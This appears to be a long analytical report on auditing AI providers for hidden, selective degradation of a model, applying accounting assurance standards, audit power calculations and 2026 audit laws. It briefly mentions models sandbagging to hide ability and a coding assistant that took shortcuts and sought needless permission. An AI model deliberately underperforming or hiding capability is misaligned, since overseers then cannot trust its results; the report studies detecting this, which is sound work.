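Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that Model M is degraded, and the auditor never raises false alarms. If the audit has 50% power, a clean report lowers that chance to 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 5.3%. With 95% power, it lowers the chance to 0.005 ÷ 0.905, or about 0.6%.

A clean report that reassures one customer may do little for a more suspicious one, who needs a stronger audit. A customer who followed the accusations of November 2026 and put the chance of selective degradation at 50% would lower it to 33% after a clean report from the weaker audit, and to about 5% after one from the stronger audit.

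False alarms also make a clean report less informative. If an auditor with 50% power also withholds clean reports from half of the honest providers, the reader who started at 10% stays at 10%, because a clean report is equally likely whether or not the model is degraded. In the AI Security Institute's auditing game, the blue team flagged benign models about as readily as sandbagging ones, so an auditor can't assume that *F* is small.

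The outcome statement suits this kind of calculation. The non-inferiority test allows at most a 5% chance of clearing a topic with a true gap of 5 points or more, so engagement risk can't exceed 5% even if the reader is certain that the model is degraded. This assumes that Reference R is sound and that Model M doesn't treat the test tasks differently from real ones. A limited engagement could use the same test with a looser error rate. If the auditor accepts a 20% chance of clearing a topic with a 5-point gap, the sample falls from about 790 tasks per system to about 360. At a 50% chance it falls to about 90, but then the auditor clears the topic whenever the measured gap is under 5 points. That level of assurance may be hard to defend as meaningful when the provider has a known motive to restrict the topic.

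Nobody has measured *W* for the conduct statement. Power also varies with the kind of departure. Suppose half of the possible breaches leave a trace in the records and the auditor finds 95% of those, while staff have kept the other half out of the records and the auditor finds only 20% of them. Overall power is 57.5%, and with a pre-audit risk of 30%, engagement risk is about 13%. Finding every breach that leaves a trace would lower engagement risk only to 12%, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from concealment.

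### Which conclusions are within reach

The standard leaves the choice of procedures to the auditor. For Model M, a reasonable plan might look like this.

| Statement | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Compare Model M with Reference R on every topic and tier, using smaller samples; review the provider's own results | Run all fifteen comparisons at full size, from accounts the provider can't identify; confirm how the provider built Reference R |
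| Conduct | Interview engineers; read the component inventory and the list of training steps; trace some requests through the logs | Test the controls over who can add a component; extract configurations and logs directly; search the training records; train copies of the model on each topic to look for hidden ability |
| Disclosure | Trigger a selection of the listed restrictions; read the published losses | Trigger every listed restriction several hundred times in each tier; match logged restrictions to notices; remeasure the published losses; check that the inventory is complete |

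An auditor can already give limited assurance on the outcome statement. Reasonable assurance should be achievable for short tasks if the provider has kept a suitable Reference R and lets the auditor verify it, but the test would have to be very large. For research projects that take days, reasonable assurance probably isn't achievable, because the auditor can't run enough of them. The provider could exclude such projects from the statement, but customers who delegate them would then learn much less from the report.

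The conduct statement is the hardest to assure. An auditor with access to the provider's records could probably give limited assurance. But reasonable assurance on the whole statement, including training, seems unachievable today, because the auditor would be asserting that the provider had built nothing to lower performance, with no proven way to find a restriction that staff were determined to hide. The provider could more realistically make a narrower statement, that its change controls worked throughout January and that every component in the approved configuration was on the inventory. Auditors could test this much as they already test controls over other software.

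For the disclosure statement, an auditor can give reasonable assurance that listed restrictions produce notices, but confirming that the list is complete is as hard as testing the conduct statement.

The standard allows separate conclusions at different levels, so an auditor could give reasonable assurance on outcomes and limited assurance on conduct. But an auditor shouldn't fall back on limited assurance just because a claim can't be tested properly. If customers mainly fear deliberate concealment and the planned procedures are very unlikely to detect it, a limited assurance conclusion may not be meaningful to them.

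### Agreed-upon procedures

A provider in that position could ask for an agreed-upon procedures engagement instead. The provider and the practitioner, sometimes with other interested parties, agree on the steps, which the practitioner then carries out, reporting the findings without drawing a conclusion. The IAASB classifies this engagement as a related service, so it provides neither limited nor reasonable assurance.

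For Model M, one agreed step might be to send 300 requests that trigger a known restriction and count the notices. The practitioner would report that 298 answers carried a notice and two did not, and readers would decide whether two was too many. Other steps might be to compare the weights in use with an archived copy, or to run a fixed set of tasks on both systems. This format is useful when readers are experts or when nobody has agreed on a tolerance. It also keeps the practitioner from claiming more than the evidence supports.

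The weakness of an agreed-upon procedures engagement is that the list of procedures may omit the step that matters. The parties settle the list in advance, whereas in an assurance engagement the auditor decides what to do and may have to do more if something unexpected turns up. In June 2026, a practitioner who had agreed to check Fable 5 only for silent switches to a weaker model would have correctly reported none, and a provider could publicise such a finding as a clean audit. Customers should therefore help write the list, and the report should make clear that nobody has concluded that the model is free of degradation.

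### The AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. Higher levels require more access and time, and make the result harder for a dishonest company to manipulate.

| Level | Typical access | Duration | Resistance to deception |
|---|---|---|---|
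| AAL-1, limited | Several model versions through an API; the ability to switch safety classifiers on and off; some internal information | A few weeks to a few months | Can't detect intentional concealment; mostly accepts the company's word |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some model internals; samples of logs and training data; staff interviews; the ability to remove all safeguards | Months | Can find negligence and selective reporting; assumes no active deception |
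| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Several years | Can find most concealment, but not compromised monitoring systems |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; inspections at short notice | Continuous | Designed to withstand a determined, well-funded cheat |

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with high uncertainty, that AAL-1 would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year with some investment. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but called both dates uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

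The June safeguard shows how the two lower levels differ in practice. An AAL-1 auditor can turn off the classifiers that block inputs and outputs, but Anthropic's hidden safeguard blocked nothing, so turning them off might not have affected it. An AAL-2 auditor can remove and examine every safeguard, and would probably have found the hidden safeguard if Anthropic had been honest about what was installed. AAL-2 also includes a search for sandbagging and a check that the audited model matches the one in use, both of which the Model M audit needs.

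Under ISAE 3000, the level of assurance depends on the risk that remains for a particular statement, whereas an AAL mainly describes the auditor's access and methods, and how much of the company the audit covers. AAL-1 therefore doesn't necessarily correspond to limited assurance, although the names match, and no higher AAL necessarily corresponds to reasonable assurance. For example, an auditor with little more than API access and a sound Reference R could give reasonable assurance on Model M's outcome statement, while an auditor with AAL-2 access might manage only limited assurance on its conduct statement.

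AAL-1 may even fall short of limited assurance. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that such engagements would not count as audits under some standards in other fields. At AAL-1 the auditor relies heavily on the company's written representations, which are never sufficient evidence on their own under ISAE 3000. At the other end of the scale, they take the idea of "very high assurance" partly from arms-control treaty verification, and accountants have no equivalent level.

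AAL-2 and reasonable assurance differ most in what they assume about the provider's honesty. Under ISAE 3000 a misstatement can be intentional, so an auditor giving reasonable assurance on the conduct statement has to consider whether the provider is lying, while an AAL-2 auditor assumes that it isn't. AAL-2 evidence would therefore rarely support reasonable assurance on conduct when the provider has an obvious motive to hide a restriction.

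### Whether AI needs its own scale

Brown thinks inventing new assurance infrastructure for AI is a mistake. He says accountants have already settled how to grade opinions, along with independence and the form of reports, and warns that starting again wastes time and may produce weaker rules. He says the field still needs criteria, guidance, and people trained in both assurance and AI. He points out that accountants extended their methods to environmental and cybersecurity claims without replacing the underlying framework.

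Brundage and colleagues also draw on the accountants' two levels of assurance, but want readers to know which kinds of error an audit could not have caught. A reader who sees only "limited assurance" doesn't know whether the auditor had two weeks of API access or six months inside the company. They also plan for situations in which one side expects the other to cheat, including possible agreements between the United States and China, where accountants' rules are less useful.

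Both camps have an interest in the outcome. Brown writes for BABL AI, an audit firm that campaigned for the European Union to base its platform audits on ISAE 3000. The AAL paper has several co-authors who work for organisations that test AI models, which would presumably get more work if auditors needed deep technical access.

For selective degradation, Brown has the better argument about the conclusion. A customer wants to know whether a particular statement is true and can't learn that from "AAL-2", and an auditor can't compare an AAL-2 audit with a 5-point tolerance. But the AALs would improve the description of the work that every ISAE 3000 report must contain, and customers wouldn't have to learn a second kind of opinion. For example, the auditor of Model M could give limited assurance on conduct, then add that the access was equivalent to AAL-2 and that the procedures would probably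 not have found a restriction that staff had agreed to hide.

### Whether readers can tell the levels apart

Having two levels is much less useful if customers don't notice which one they have been given, and the IAASB clearly sees that risk. A limited assurance report must state that its assurance is "substantially lower" than a reasonable assurance engagement would have provided. An auditor may not convey a conclusion through a symbol alone, so a badge on Model M's product page would need to come with a written report, for example through a link. If a law dictates the report's wording, the auditor must consider whether readers might misunderstand it. If they might, and further explanation wouldn't help, the auditor must refuse the work unless the law compels them to accept it.

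These rules govern what the auditor writes, but most customers will probably hear about the audit from a headline or from the provider. Either could easily turn "nothing has come to our attention" into "auditor finds no degradation". Two news outlets misreported the June safeguard's mechanism, and the difference between limited and reasonable assurance is subtler than that mechanism.

An auditor could test the wording before using it by showing one group of customers the limited conclusion and another the reasonable one, then asking each person how likely it is that Model M is degraded. If the two groups give about the same answers, the labels have failed to convey the difference in assurance, and the report should describe in plain language what the auditor could have missed. For instance, it might state that the test would miss a 5-point loss about one time in five. People may misread this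 too, but it is more concrete than the word "limited".

### Audit laws of 2026

The law could set the assurance level for both sides. For example, Brown reports that the European Commission specified reasonable assurance for the European Union's audits of very large online platforms.

In the United States, Illinois went furthest in 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the governor signed SB 315 on 6 July and that the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its main obligations apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that, from 2028 at the earliest, these developers must each hire an independent third party every year to audit their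 compliance with the Act and assess their internal controls.

Cooley compares this duty to the European platform audits, but the comparison may not extend to the level of assurance. The bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) mentions rules on access, reporting, retention and publication for the Illinois audits, but not a level of assurance. The Act itself may still set one. If it doesn't, two developers could both comply with audits of very different strength.

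An Illinois audit wouldn't necessarily help a customer worried about selective degradation. The Act concerns catastrophic risk, and a developer could list a restriction on AI research as one of its safeguards. The auditor might then check that the restriction works, which wouldn't help a customer who wants assurance that there is no such restriction.

California's AB 1405, which became law on 9 September 2026, regulates auditors. According to the official digest, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public registry by 1 January 2029, after which unregistered people may not sell audits covered by the law. Auditors must meet standards of independence, with some exemptions for licensed accountants, and must sign and date a statement that they followed the law. The digest mentions no level of assurance, and readers cannot judge from the signed statement how much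 risk of error remains.

A related California bill could cause more confusion because its two proposed standards sound like levels of assurance but are criteria. *SB 813* (2026), a 1 July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a proposed commission that would write a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard" for auditors to apply. A system that meets the advanced standard is supposed to be safer, but an auditor could conclude that a system meets it with either limited or reasonable assurance. The analysis also describes a proposal by Anthropic for an independent evaluator to review a developer's risk report and publish any disagreement with its main claims. This would give readers an informed second opinion, but the proposal as outlined in the analysis has no stated level of assurance.

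The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker still. The Associated Press (September 2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that six technology companies had agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Because the accord is voluntary, a signatory could in practice buy whichever level of assurance it preferred.

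## Clean, qualified, adverse and disclaimed conclusions

After testing Model M, the auditor must reach a clean, qualified, adverse or disclaimed conclusion. Under ISAE 3000, the choice depends on whether the problem is a departure from the criteria or a lack of evidence, whether it is material, and whether it is pervasive, which roughly means it affects the provider's statement as a whole.

### The decision rule

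The auditor first decides whether a problem is a departure from the criteria or a scope limitation. It is a departure if there is enough evidence to show that the provider's statement is wrong, and a scope limitation if the auditor can't get the evidence needed to tell. The IAASB lists three sources of scope limitations: events beyond the provider's control, the nature or timing of the auditor's work, and restrictions imposed by the provider or the engaging party. For Model M, respective examples might be a failed disk that held January's logs, a configuration that the provider replaced before the auditor arrived, and a refusal to open the training records. None of these counts as a scope limitation if the auditor can get enough evidence another way.

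For the outcome statement, a clear breach of the tolerance on any topic is a departure. If a test is inconclusive, the auditor should run more tasks. The inconclusive result becomes a scope limitation only if more testing is impossible, perhaps because the provider has deleted Reference R.

The auditor then decides whether the problem is material. For the outcome statement, the tolerance determines this. The conduct statement has no tolerance for components that the provider designed to lower performance, so even a steering vector that lowers performance by 2 points is a material departure. Auditors also have to consider uncorrected faults together. One missing notice in 300 may not be material, but the same fault in ten restrictions could be. If nothing is material, the conclusion is clean.

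For a material problem, the auditor then decides whether it is pervasive. ISAE 3000 explains this step in prose, but financial auditors have a table for it, which the Irish audit regulator reproduces in IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026). Adapted to Model M, it looks like this:

| Problem | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| Departure from the criteria | Qualified | Adverse |
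| Scope limitation | Qualified | Disclaimer |

In a qualified conclusion, "except for the effects" of a matter means that the auditor found something wrong, while "except for the possible effects" means that the auditor couldn't determine whether something was wrong. An auditor who has both problems must describe both, so a provider can't use missing records to keep a known breach out of the report.

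### What "pervasive" could mean for a model

The IAASB calls a problem pervasive if it isn't confined to specific aspects of the statement, if the aspects it affects make up a substantial proportion of the whole, or if it concerns a disclosure fundamental to readers' understanding. The IAASB sets no percentage threshold, so the auditor uses judgement to decide whether a problem meets any of these criteria.

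The effects of an incomplete component inventory aren't confined to any topic, because an unlisted component could affect all of them. The proportion affected is harder to judge. A restriction on accelerator design affects one of Model M's five topics, or 20%, but it might affect a tiny share of all traffic and nearly everything a chip designer asks. Share of traffic is a bad measure because hardly any selective degradation would count as pervasive. Counting topics is better, but the provider helps write the list, and the same restriction would affect only 2% of a list of fifty topics. The auditor could instead weight the topics by how much the intended users depend on them. The weights should be settled along with the other criteria, before anyone knows the results.

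If a claim covers only one topic, a material problem with that topic will usually be pervasive. IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025), non-authoritative guidance by the board's staff, describes a comparable example in which a company must report its water usage to a local authority. If faulty systems leave the auditor without evidence about the water usage, the auditor may have to disclaim a conclusion. If the auditor finds several material errors that the company won't correct, the conclusion may be adverse.

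The same guidance suggests an adverse conclusion for a company that omits required disclosures about a matter that readers focus on. A secret restriction on AI research could fit that description even if it affected only one topic in five, because readers of a report on Model M mainly want to know whether such restrictions exist. This reasoning would not extend to a bug that removed the notices from one restriction in one tier, because the fault would be material to the customers in that tier but would not cast doubt on the rest of the statement.

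### Additions that leave the conclusion unchanged

An "emphasis of matter" paragraph directs readers to something in the provider's statement that is fundamental to understanding it. An "other matter" paragraph covers something outside the statement, such as the fact that another firm audited Model M the year before.

A statement of inherent limitations describes the difficulties in measuring the subject. For Model M, the auditor might explain that the same request can produce different answers on different runs, or that a result for January doesn't cover later configurations. If the criteria serve a special purpose, the report must warn readers that the information may not suit other purposes. A report based on one chip company's workloads would need this warning. The auditor can also restrict who may use the report, and in this case might limit its distribution to that company.

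None of these additions can make up for missing evidence. The auditor has to word them so that readers understand that the conclusion is unmodified, and an unmodified conclusion implies that the auditor had enough evidence for it. If an auditor gave a clean conclusion on Model M's training and then added that they had not seen the training records, the addition would remove the basis for the conclusion. *How to report an emphasis of matter under COVID-19*, guidance from the British accountancy body ICAEW, states that in financial audits an emphasis paragraph is no substitute for a qualified or adverse opinion or a disclaimer. Restricting the readership doesn't help either, since a small group of readers needs evidence as much as a large one.

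Auditors may be most tempted to misuse the section on inherent limitations, because "we could not see the records" sounds like a limitation. A practical test is whether more access would solve the problem. Random variation between answers is inherent because it would remain even if the provider opened every file, whereas closed training records are a scope limitation. IAASB's *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025), a newer standard for sustainability reports, covers the similar case where a company can't get information from its suppliers. Under it, the auditor may describe the difficulty but mustn't imply that it reduces the auditor's responsibility for getting evidence.

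Undiscovered sandbagging is harder to classify. It looks like an inherent limitation because even the provider may have no reliable way to detect it, but the auditor still lacks the evidence to support a provider's claim that its model doesn't sandbag. The better solution is to narrow the claim, as the Model M statement does by excluding any weakness the model shares with Reference R.

Emphasis paragraphs lose their value if auditors use them routinely. ICAEW cautioned that regulators might challenge firms that added one for most companies affected by COVID-19. If an auditor warned in every report that AI models are unpredictable, readers would soon learn to skip the warning.

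### Separate conclusions for separate topics

A single conclusion covering five topics is of little use to a customer who designs accelerators. The auditor could instead give a separate conclusion on each topic. A restriction on accelerator design might lead to a qualified conclusion on the five topics together, but it would make a separate conclusion on accelerator design adverse because it affects that whole topic. The other four topics could still get clean conclusions.

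If the provider restricted accelerator design, the auditor could give clean conclusions on other topics only if the evidence for each is independent of that problem. The auditor's own test results on software engineering, for example, would be no less reliable. But the component inventory supports the conduct statement for every topic, so if the provider falsified it, the auditor can't assume that only one topic is affected.

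The auditor also has to decide in advance whether to give one overall conclusion or separate ones. In financial audits, IAASA forbids a report that gives an adverse opinion or a disclaimer on the accounts as a whole and a clean opinion on part of them, because the two would contradict each other. A report on Model M can avoid this contradiction by having no overall conclusion. The auditor shouldn't switch to separate conclusions after seeing the results, because the provider could then get four clean conclusions and one failure instead of an adverse conclusion overall.

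Separate conclusions also make at least one wrong clean result more likely. A single conclusion on all fifteen comparisons carries a 5% risk of being wrongly clean, while each of fifteen separate conclusions carries its own 5% risk. If every comparison had a true gap of exactly 5 points and the tests were independent, the chance of wrongly clearing at least one would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. A reader interested in one topic still faces only a 5% risk. But a provider could advertise whichever topic happened to pass, so the report should show all the results together.

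Fifteen comparisons and three statements could produce dozens of conclusions, which few customers would read. A reasonable compromise seems to be one conclusion on outcomes for each topic, plus one on conduct and one on disclosure that each cover all topics. This also matches how the auditor gathers evidence, measuring outcomes topic by topic but checking conduct and disclosure mostly from shared records. If the levels of assurance differ, the auditor must state in the report which level applies to each part.

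### Five illustrative conclusions

The drafts below are illustrative, and no standard-setter has approved their wording. They concern Model M on 31 January 2027 and show only the conclusion and the main basis for it. For simplicity, each covers one statement across all five topics. In the first two cases, the restriction is a steering vector that lowers the success rate on accelerator design by 12 percentage points in every tier, and users get no notice.

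Suppose the provider has left this restriction off the inventory and denies that it exists. The auditor was engaged to give limited assurance on the conduct statement and has found the vector in the live configuration.

> **Adverse conclusion.** The provider's statement that it operated no component designed to lower Model M's performance on the five topics is materially wrong because of the restriction described below. **Basis for adverse conclusion.** A steering vector lowered Model M's success rate on accelerator design by 12 percentage points in all three tiers. A classifier activated the vector only for that topic. The provider left the vector off the inventory it gave us and disputes our finding.

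A qualified conclusion would imply that the statement holds for the four topics other than accelerator design, but much of the evidence for that came from a provider that supplied a false inventory. Some auditors would still prefer to qualify, because the restriction affects only one topic. The outcome statement depends less on the provider's word, so the auditor could qualify it for accelerator design alone, after checking again how the provider built Reference R.

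The IAASB gives the same model text for adverse conclusions at limited and reasonable assurance. This makes sense, because an auditor needs very wide access to say that no hidden component exists, but one well-documented component is enough to show that the statement is wrong. If the provider argued that the vector had an innocent purpose, such as shortening answers, the auditor would have to investigate. But the conduct statement also rules out any component the provider knew was causing a loss of more than 5 points.

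In the second case, the provider disclosed the same restriction from the start, but only deep inside a long technical document. It listed the vector in the inventory and made an exception for it in the conduct statement, so that statement is accurate. But the disclosure statement is inaccurate, because the provider promised in it to include a notice with every affected answer and did not.

> **Qualified conclusion (limited assurance).** Based on our work, except for the effects of the missing notices on accelerator design, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the provider's disclosure statement is materially wrong. **Basis for qualified conclusion.** A restriction lowered Model M's success rate on accelerator design by 12 percentage points in all three tiers. The provider described the restriction in a technical document but put no notice on the affected answers.

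A reasonable assurance conclusion would begin "In our opinion, except for the effects of the missing notices" and then affirm that the statement is fairly stated. The auditor would need much stronger evidence that the inventory is complete.

A customer who designs chips could reasonably object that a disclosure nobody reads is no better than a secret, and a separate disclosure conclusion on accelerator design would be adverse. But the provider was open with the auditor, so there is no new reason to doubt the rest of the inventory. Providers would also have less reason to disclose anything if obscure disclosure got the same verdict as a denial.

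Under weaker criteria that accepted any public disclosure, the conclusion would be clean. The auditor could then add an emphasis of matter paragraph, but only if the provider's statement mentioned the restriction, because such a paragraph can refer only to information in that statement.

The third provider uses a visible fallback like the one Anthropic adopted in June 2026. An older model answers flagged requests about pretraining pipelines, and the provider tells the user when this happens. The auditor gives reasonable assurance on a narrower disclosure statement that covers only the restrictions listed in the inventory.

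> **Reasonable assurance opinion.** In our opinion, the provider's statement that each restriction on its inventory produced a notice with every affected answer is fairly stated, in all material respects. **Emphasis of matter.** We draw attention to note 2 of the statement, where the provider explains that an older model answers flagged requests about pretraining pipelines. The provider puts these flagged requests at 6% of requests on that topic. We have not modified our opinion because of this matter.

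The opinion is clean because nothing departs from the disclosure criteria. Customers may get worse answers, but they can see when it happens and go elsewhere. Without the emphasis paragraph, a reader could take a clean opinion to mean that Model M answers every request itself. As in the second case, the provider would need an exception in its conduct statement. The outcome statement could also fail, since it excludes answers with notices only up to 10% of the tasks on a topic. If the fallback affected 14% of the test tasks, the auditor would have to modify the outcome conclusion even though every notice appeared.

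The fourth auditor has only ordinary customer accounts but has to report on the whole serving stack. An auditor would normally decline such work, but may have to report if a law requires the engagement or the provider withdraws promised access.

> **Disclaimer of conclusion.** The provider engaged us to give limited assurance on its statements about Model M's whole serving stack. Because we had only public access, we could not get enough evidence to form a conclusion, and we do not express one. **Basis for disclaimer.** We could send requests and read the answers. The provider did not let us inspect the weights, system prompts, classifiers, routing rules or logs, and we found no other way to establish what they contained.

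An adverse conclusion would be wrong because the auditor has no evidence of a departure. A qualified one would be too mild because the missing evidence affects every topic. In a similar example from KPMG's *Understanding Modified Assurance Conclusions* (2025), an auditor who can't get into overseas factories might disclaim a conclusion on a company's claims about working conditions there. Only the name of the level would change for reasonable assurance.

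The IAASB staff leave the summary of work out of their model disclaimer because it could suggest that the work was enough to support a conclusion. They also describe the auditor as "engaged to conduct" the work rather than as having conducted it. Adding that 10,000 test questions revealed nothing suspicious could give the same impression as a summary of work. If customers would find the test results useful, the auditor can publish them in a separate report on agreed-upon procedures.

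In the last case, the provider gives the auditor access to everything except the training records for accelerator design. IAASA requires a financial auditor in this position to ask management to lift the restriction and, if it refuses, to inform the people who oversee management and look for other evidence. The auditor of Model M could train a copy of the model on accelerator tasks to look for hidden ability. But that wouldn't show whether the provider had designed a training step to suppress it, so the scope limitation remains.

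> **Qualified conclusion (limited assurance)**
>
> Based on our work, except for the possible effects of the provider's refusal to show us its training records for accelerator design, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the provider's conduct statement is materially wrong.
>
> **Basis for qualified conclusion.** The provider refused to show us these records, citing trade secrets, so we could not determine whether it had used a training step designed to lower performance on accelerator design. We examined the training records for the other four topics and the serving stack for all five.

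A qualified conclusion is defensible if the provider has a credible reason for refusing to hand over records on one topic and the rest of the evidence is sound. But it also gives a provider that has secretly limited its model a reason to refuse, since handing over the records would lead to an adverse conclusion and refusing might lead only to a qualified one. The auditor should treat the refusal as a sign of higher risk and examine the other topics more closely. The auditor could also offer to read the records on the provider's premises, which would address most concerns about trade secrets. If the provider rejects that too, a disclaimer would be more appropriate, because the auditor can no longer be confident that the problem is limited to one topic.

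The auditor could also withdraw. The IAASB accepts that this may be appropriate when a provider imposes a new restriction after the auditor has accepted a limited assurance engagement. In financial audits, IAASA prefers withdrawal to a disclaimer if management's restriction is serious enough and the law allows it. But a published disclaimer is more useful to Model M's customers than a quiet withdrawal. The engagement terms could require the provider to announce any withdrawal and the reason for it.

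### Whether readers will take a qualification as approval

A provider could easily use a qualified conclusion in advertising. "Independently audited" would be true of Model M in all five cases except perhaps the fourth. Readers who aren't accountants may think "except for" introduces a minor detail, and a badge wouldn't include the qualification.

The rules on layout are a partial answer. For sustainability reports, the IAASB requires the conclusion to come first, under a heading that includes the word "Qualified", "Adverse" or "Disclaimer", followed directly by the basis for it. ISAE 3000 requires a section describing the problem but is less strict about where it goes, so an auditor of AI models would do well to adopt the stricter layout. In financial audits, IAASA also requires the auditor to quantify a misstatement where practicable. A loss of "12 percentage points" is harder to mistake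 for approval than "a matter described below". Anyone who doubts a badge should also be able to check the written report that has to accompany it. If the full report is public, journalists and competitors can check it for customers who don't.

These protections work only if someone opens the report, so the drafts above state the problem in the conclusion itself, whereas the IAASB's models refer readers to another section. The engagement terms could also forbid the provider to quote the conclusion without its exception or to display a badge unless the conclusion is clean. They could let the auditor publicly correct misleading claims.

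One provision of ISAE 3000 leaves a loophole. If the provider's statement admits a material breach and the terms require the auditor to report on the statement itself, the auditor may give a clean conclusion because the admission is accurate, and point out the breach in an emphasis paragraph. A provider that secretly restricted accelerator design could therefore receive a clean conclusion by admitting it in its statement. The auditor should refuse such terms and report on how the provider treated users, measured against the criteria, which would lead to a qualified or adverse conclusion.

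Sustainability reporting may soon show how readers react to qualifications. KPMG expects modified conclusions to become more common while companies adjust to new reporting rules, then less common as their processes mature. It advises boards to plan how they will explain a modified conclusion to investors, customers and others. KPMG offers no figures, and as an audit firm it has an interest in presenting these conclusions as a normal stage of improvement. If most early reports carry qualifications, readers might learn to look for the basis paragraph, or they might stop noticing the word "qualified".

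AI providers would probably give the same explanation. It would be fair for a company that had never kept an inventory of its components, but it would not explain a refusal to open existing records.

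## How a conclusion ages when the provider changes the system

A clean conclusion on Model M describes the system as of 31 January 2027. Someone reading it in April can apply it to the current system only if nothing relevant has changed since then. The auditor therefore has to record exactly which system they examined, and readers need a way to find out when that system is no longer in use.

### Version, configuration and date

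A provider can change a system without changing its product name. Fable 5 kept its name in June when Anthropic replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible fallback. The model's weights can change too. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, the name Claude Mythos Preview covers both an early internal checkpoint (a saved state of the model) and a much stronger April version, which Anthropic gave to partners in its security programme, Project Glasswing. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested a newer checkpoint about a month after launch. It completed one simulated network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview had improved, but a provider could also switch to a weaker checkpoint under the same name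 without announcing it.

The conclusion should therefore name the weights, the configuration, and a date or period. The auditor can publish a hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes. The auditor can do the same for the system prompts, classifier settings, routing rules, default effort in each tier, and tool harness (the software that gives the model its tools and keeps track of a session). A hash doesn't reveal what is in a file, so a provider that treats its settings as trade secrets could accept this. But outsiders can't compute the hash of a system on the provider's servers, so they depend on the provider or the auditor to tell them when it stops matching.

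Test results need the same labels. In the 25 June edition of the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic (2026) corrected its account of a benchmark called BenchCAD. It had described a grading change that had not yet been applied to the runs behind the published scores, so readers had been matching those scores to the wrong version of the test. Comparisons between models need a version label for each model. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic rates Fable 5.2 roughly on par with Opus 5.5 in the research areas where Anthropic limited Fable 5.2. That gives customers a rough idea of the limit's size, but the comparison stops being accurate if Anthropic changes Opus 5.5.

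### Changes that can undo a conclusion

Most of the changes that could make a conclusion about Model M out of date are hard to see from outside.

| Change | What an outsider can see | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | A new name or model identifier, if the provider gives one | Two versions of Mythos Preview shared a name |
| System prompt | Often only a change in the style of the answers | An instruction to write less made Claude Code worse for four days |
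| Classifier | The notices it triggers, but not how sensitive it is | Fable 5.2 blocks far fewer requests than Fable 5.1 |
| Router | The name of the model that answers, if the provider shows it | Some blocked requests to Fable 5.2 go to Opus 4.8 |
| Default effort | A changelog entry, or quicker and shallower answers | Claude Code's default fell from high to medium |
| Tool harness | A version number at most, but not its bugs | A bug made Claude Code discard its own reasoning |

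Even a welcome change can make an audit report inaccurate. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and about 40% fewer in biology. An auditor who had measured how often Fable 5.1 gave restriction notices would have had to repeat the measurement on Fable 5.2.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, at intervals of 84 and 69 days. Configurations can change much faster. Anthropic reversed the hidden restriction within two days, and the changelog in its revised card records that it also removed a footnote about the alignment of models with the earlier safeguards because it was "no longer relevant". Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stopped on 12 June after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's archive page *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. An auditor who tested Fable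 5 on launch day could have made a correct finding about the hidden restriction, but it would have been out of date before the report was finished.

### The Claude Code decline of spring 2026

Claude Code got worse in the spring of 2026 because of several changes that did not involve a new model. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 14 April 2026) reported complaints that Claude ignored instructions, took inappropriate shortcuts and made more mistakes in complex work. The best-known complaint was an analysis apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. According to the analysis, between late February and early March Claude stopped reading several files before making a change and began editing with much less context. It also gave up early more often and asked for permission it didn't need.

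Anthropic's explanation shifted over the following weeks. Its early communications implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, then said the company had lowered the default effort because users felt the tool consumed too many tokens, and that a pop-up and the public changelog had told them so. He also thought Laurenzo had misread some of her data, because Anthropic had hidden part of the model's reasoning from view and had not reduced it. On 23 April Anthropic published an engineering account that named three causes:

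- On 4 March it lowered the default effort from high to medium to make answers faster, which it later called the wrong trade-off. It reversed this by 7 April.
- On 26 March it shipped the bug that made Claude forgetful in idle sessions, and it fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added a system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

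At least one of these changes was active for about 41 of the 47 days between 4 March and 20 April. An auditor who tested Claude Code on 3 March or 12 April would have missed all three. A report from either date could have been accurate for the day of the test but would have misled a customer who used the tool in late March. According to Anthropic, the changes never affected the API, so tests through it would not have detected them on any date.

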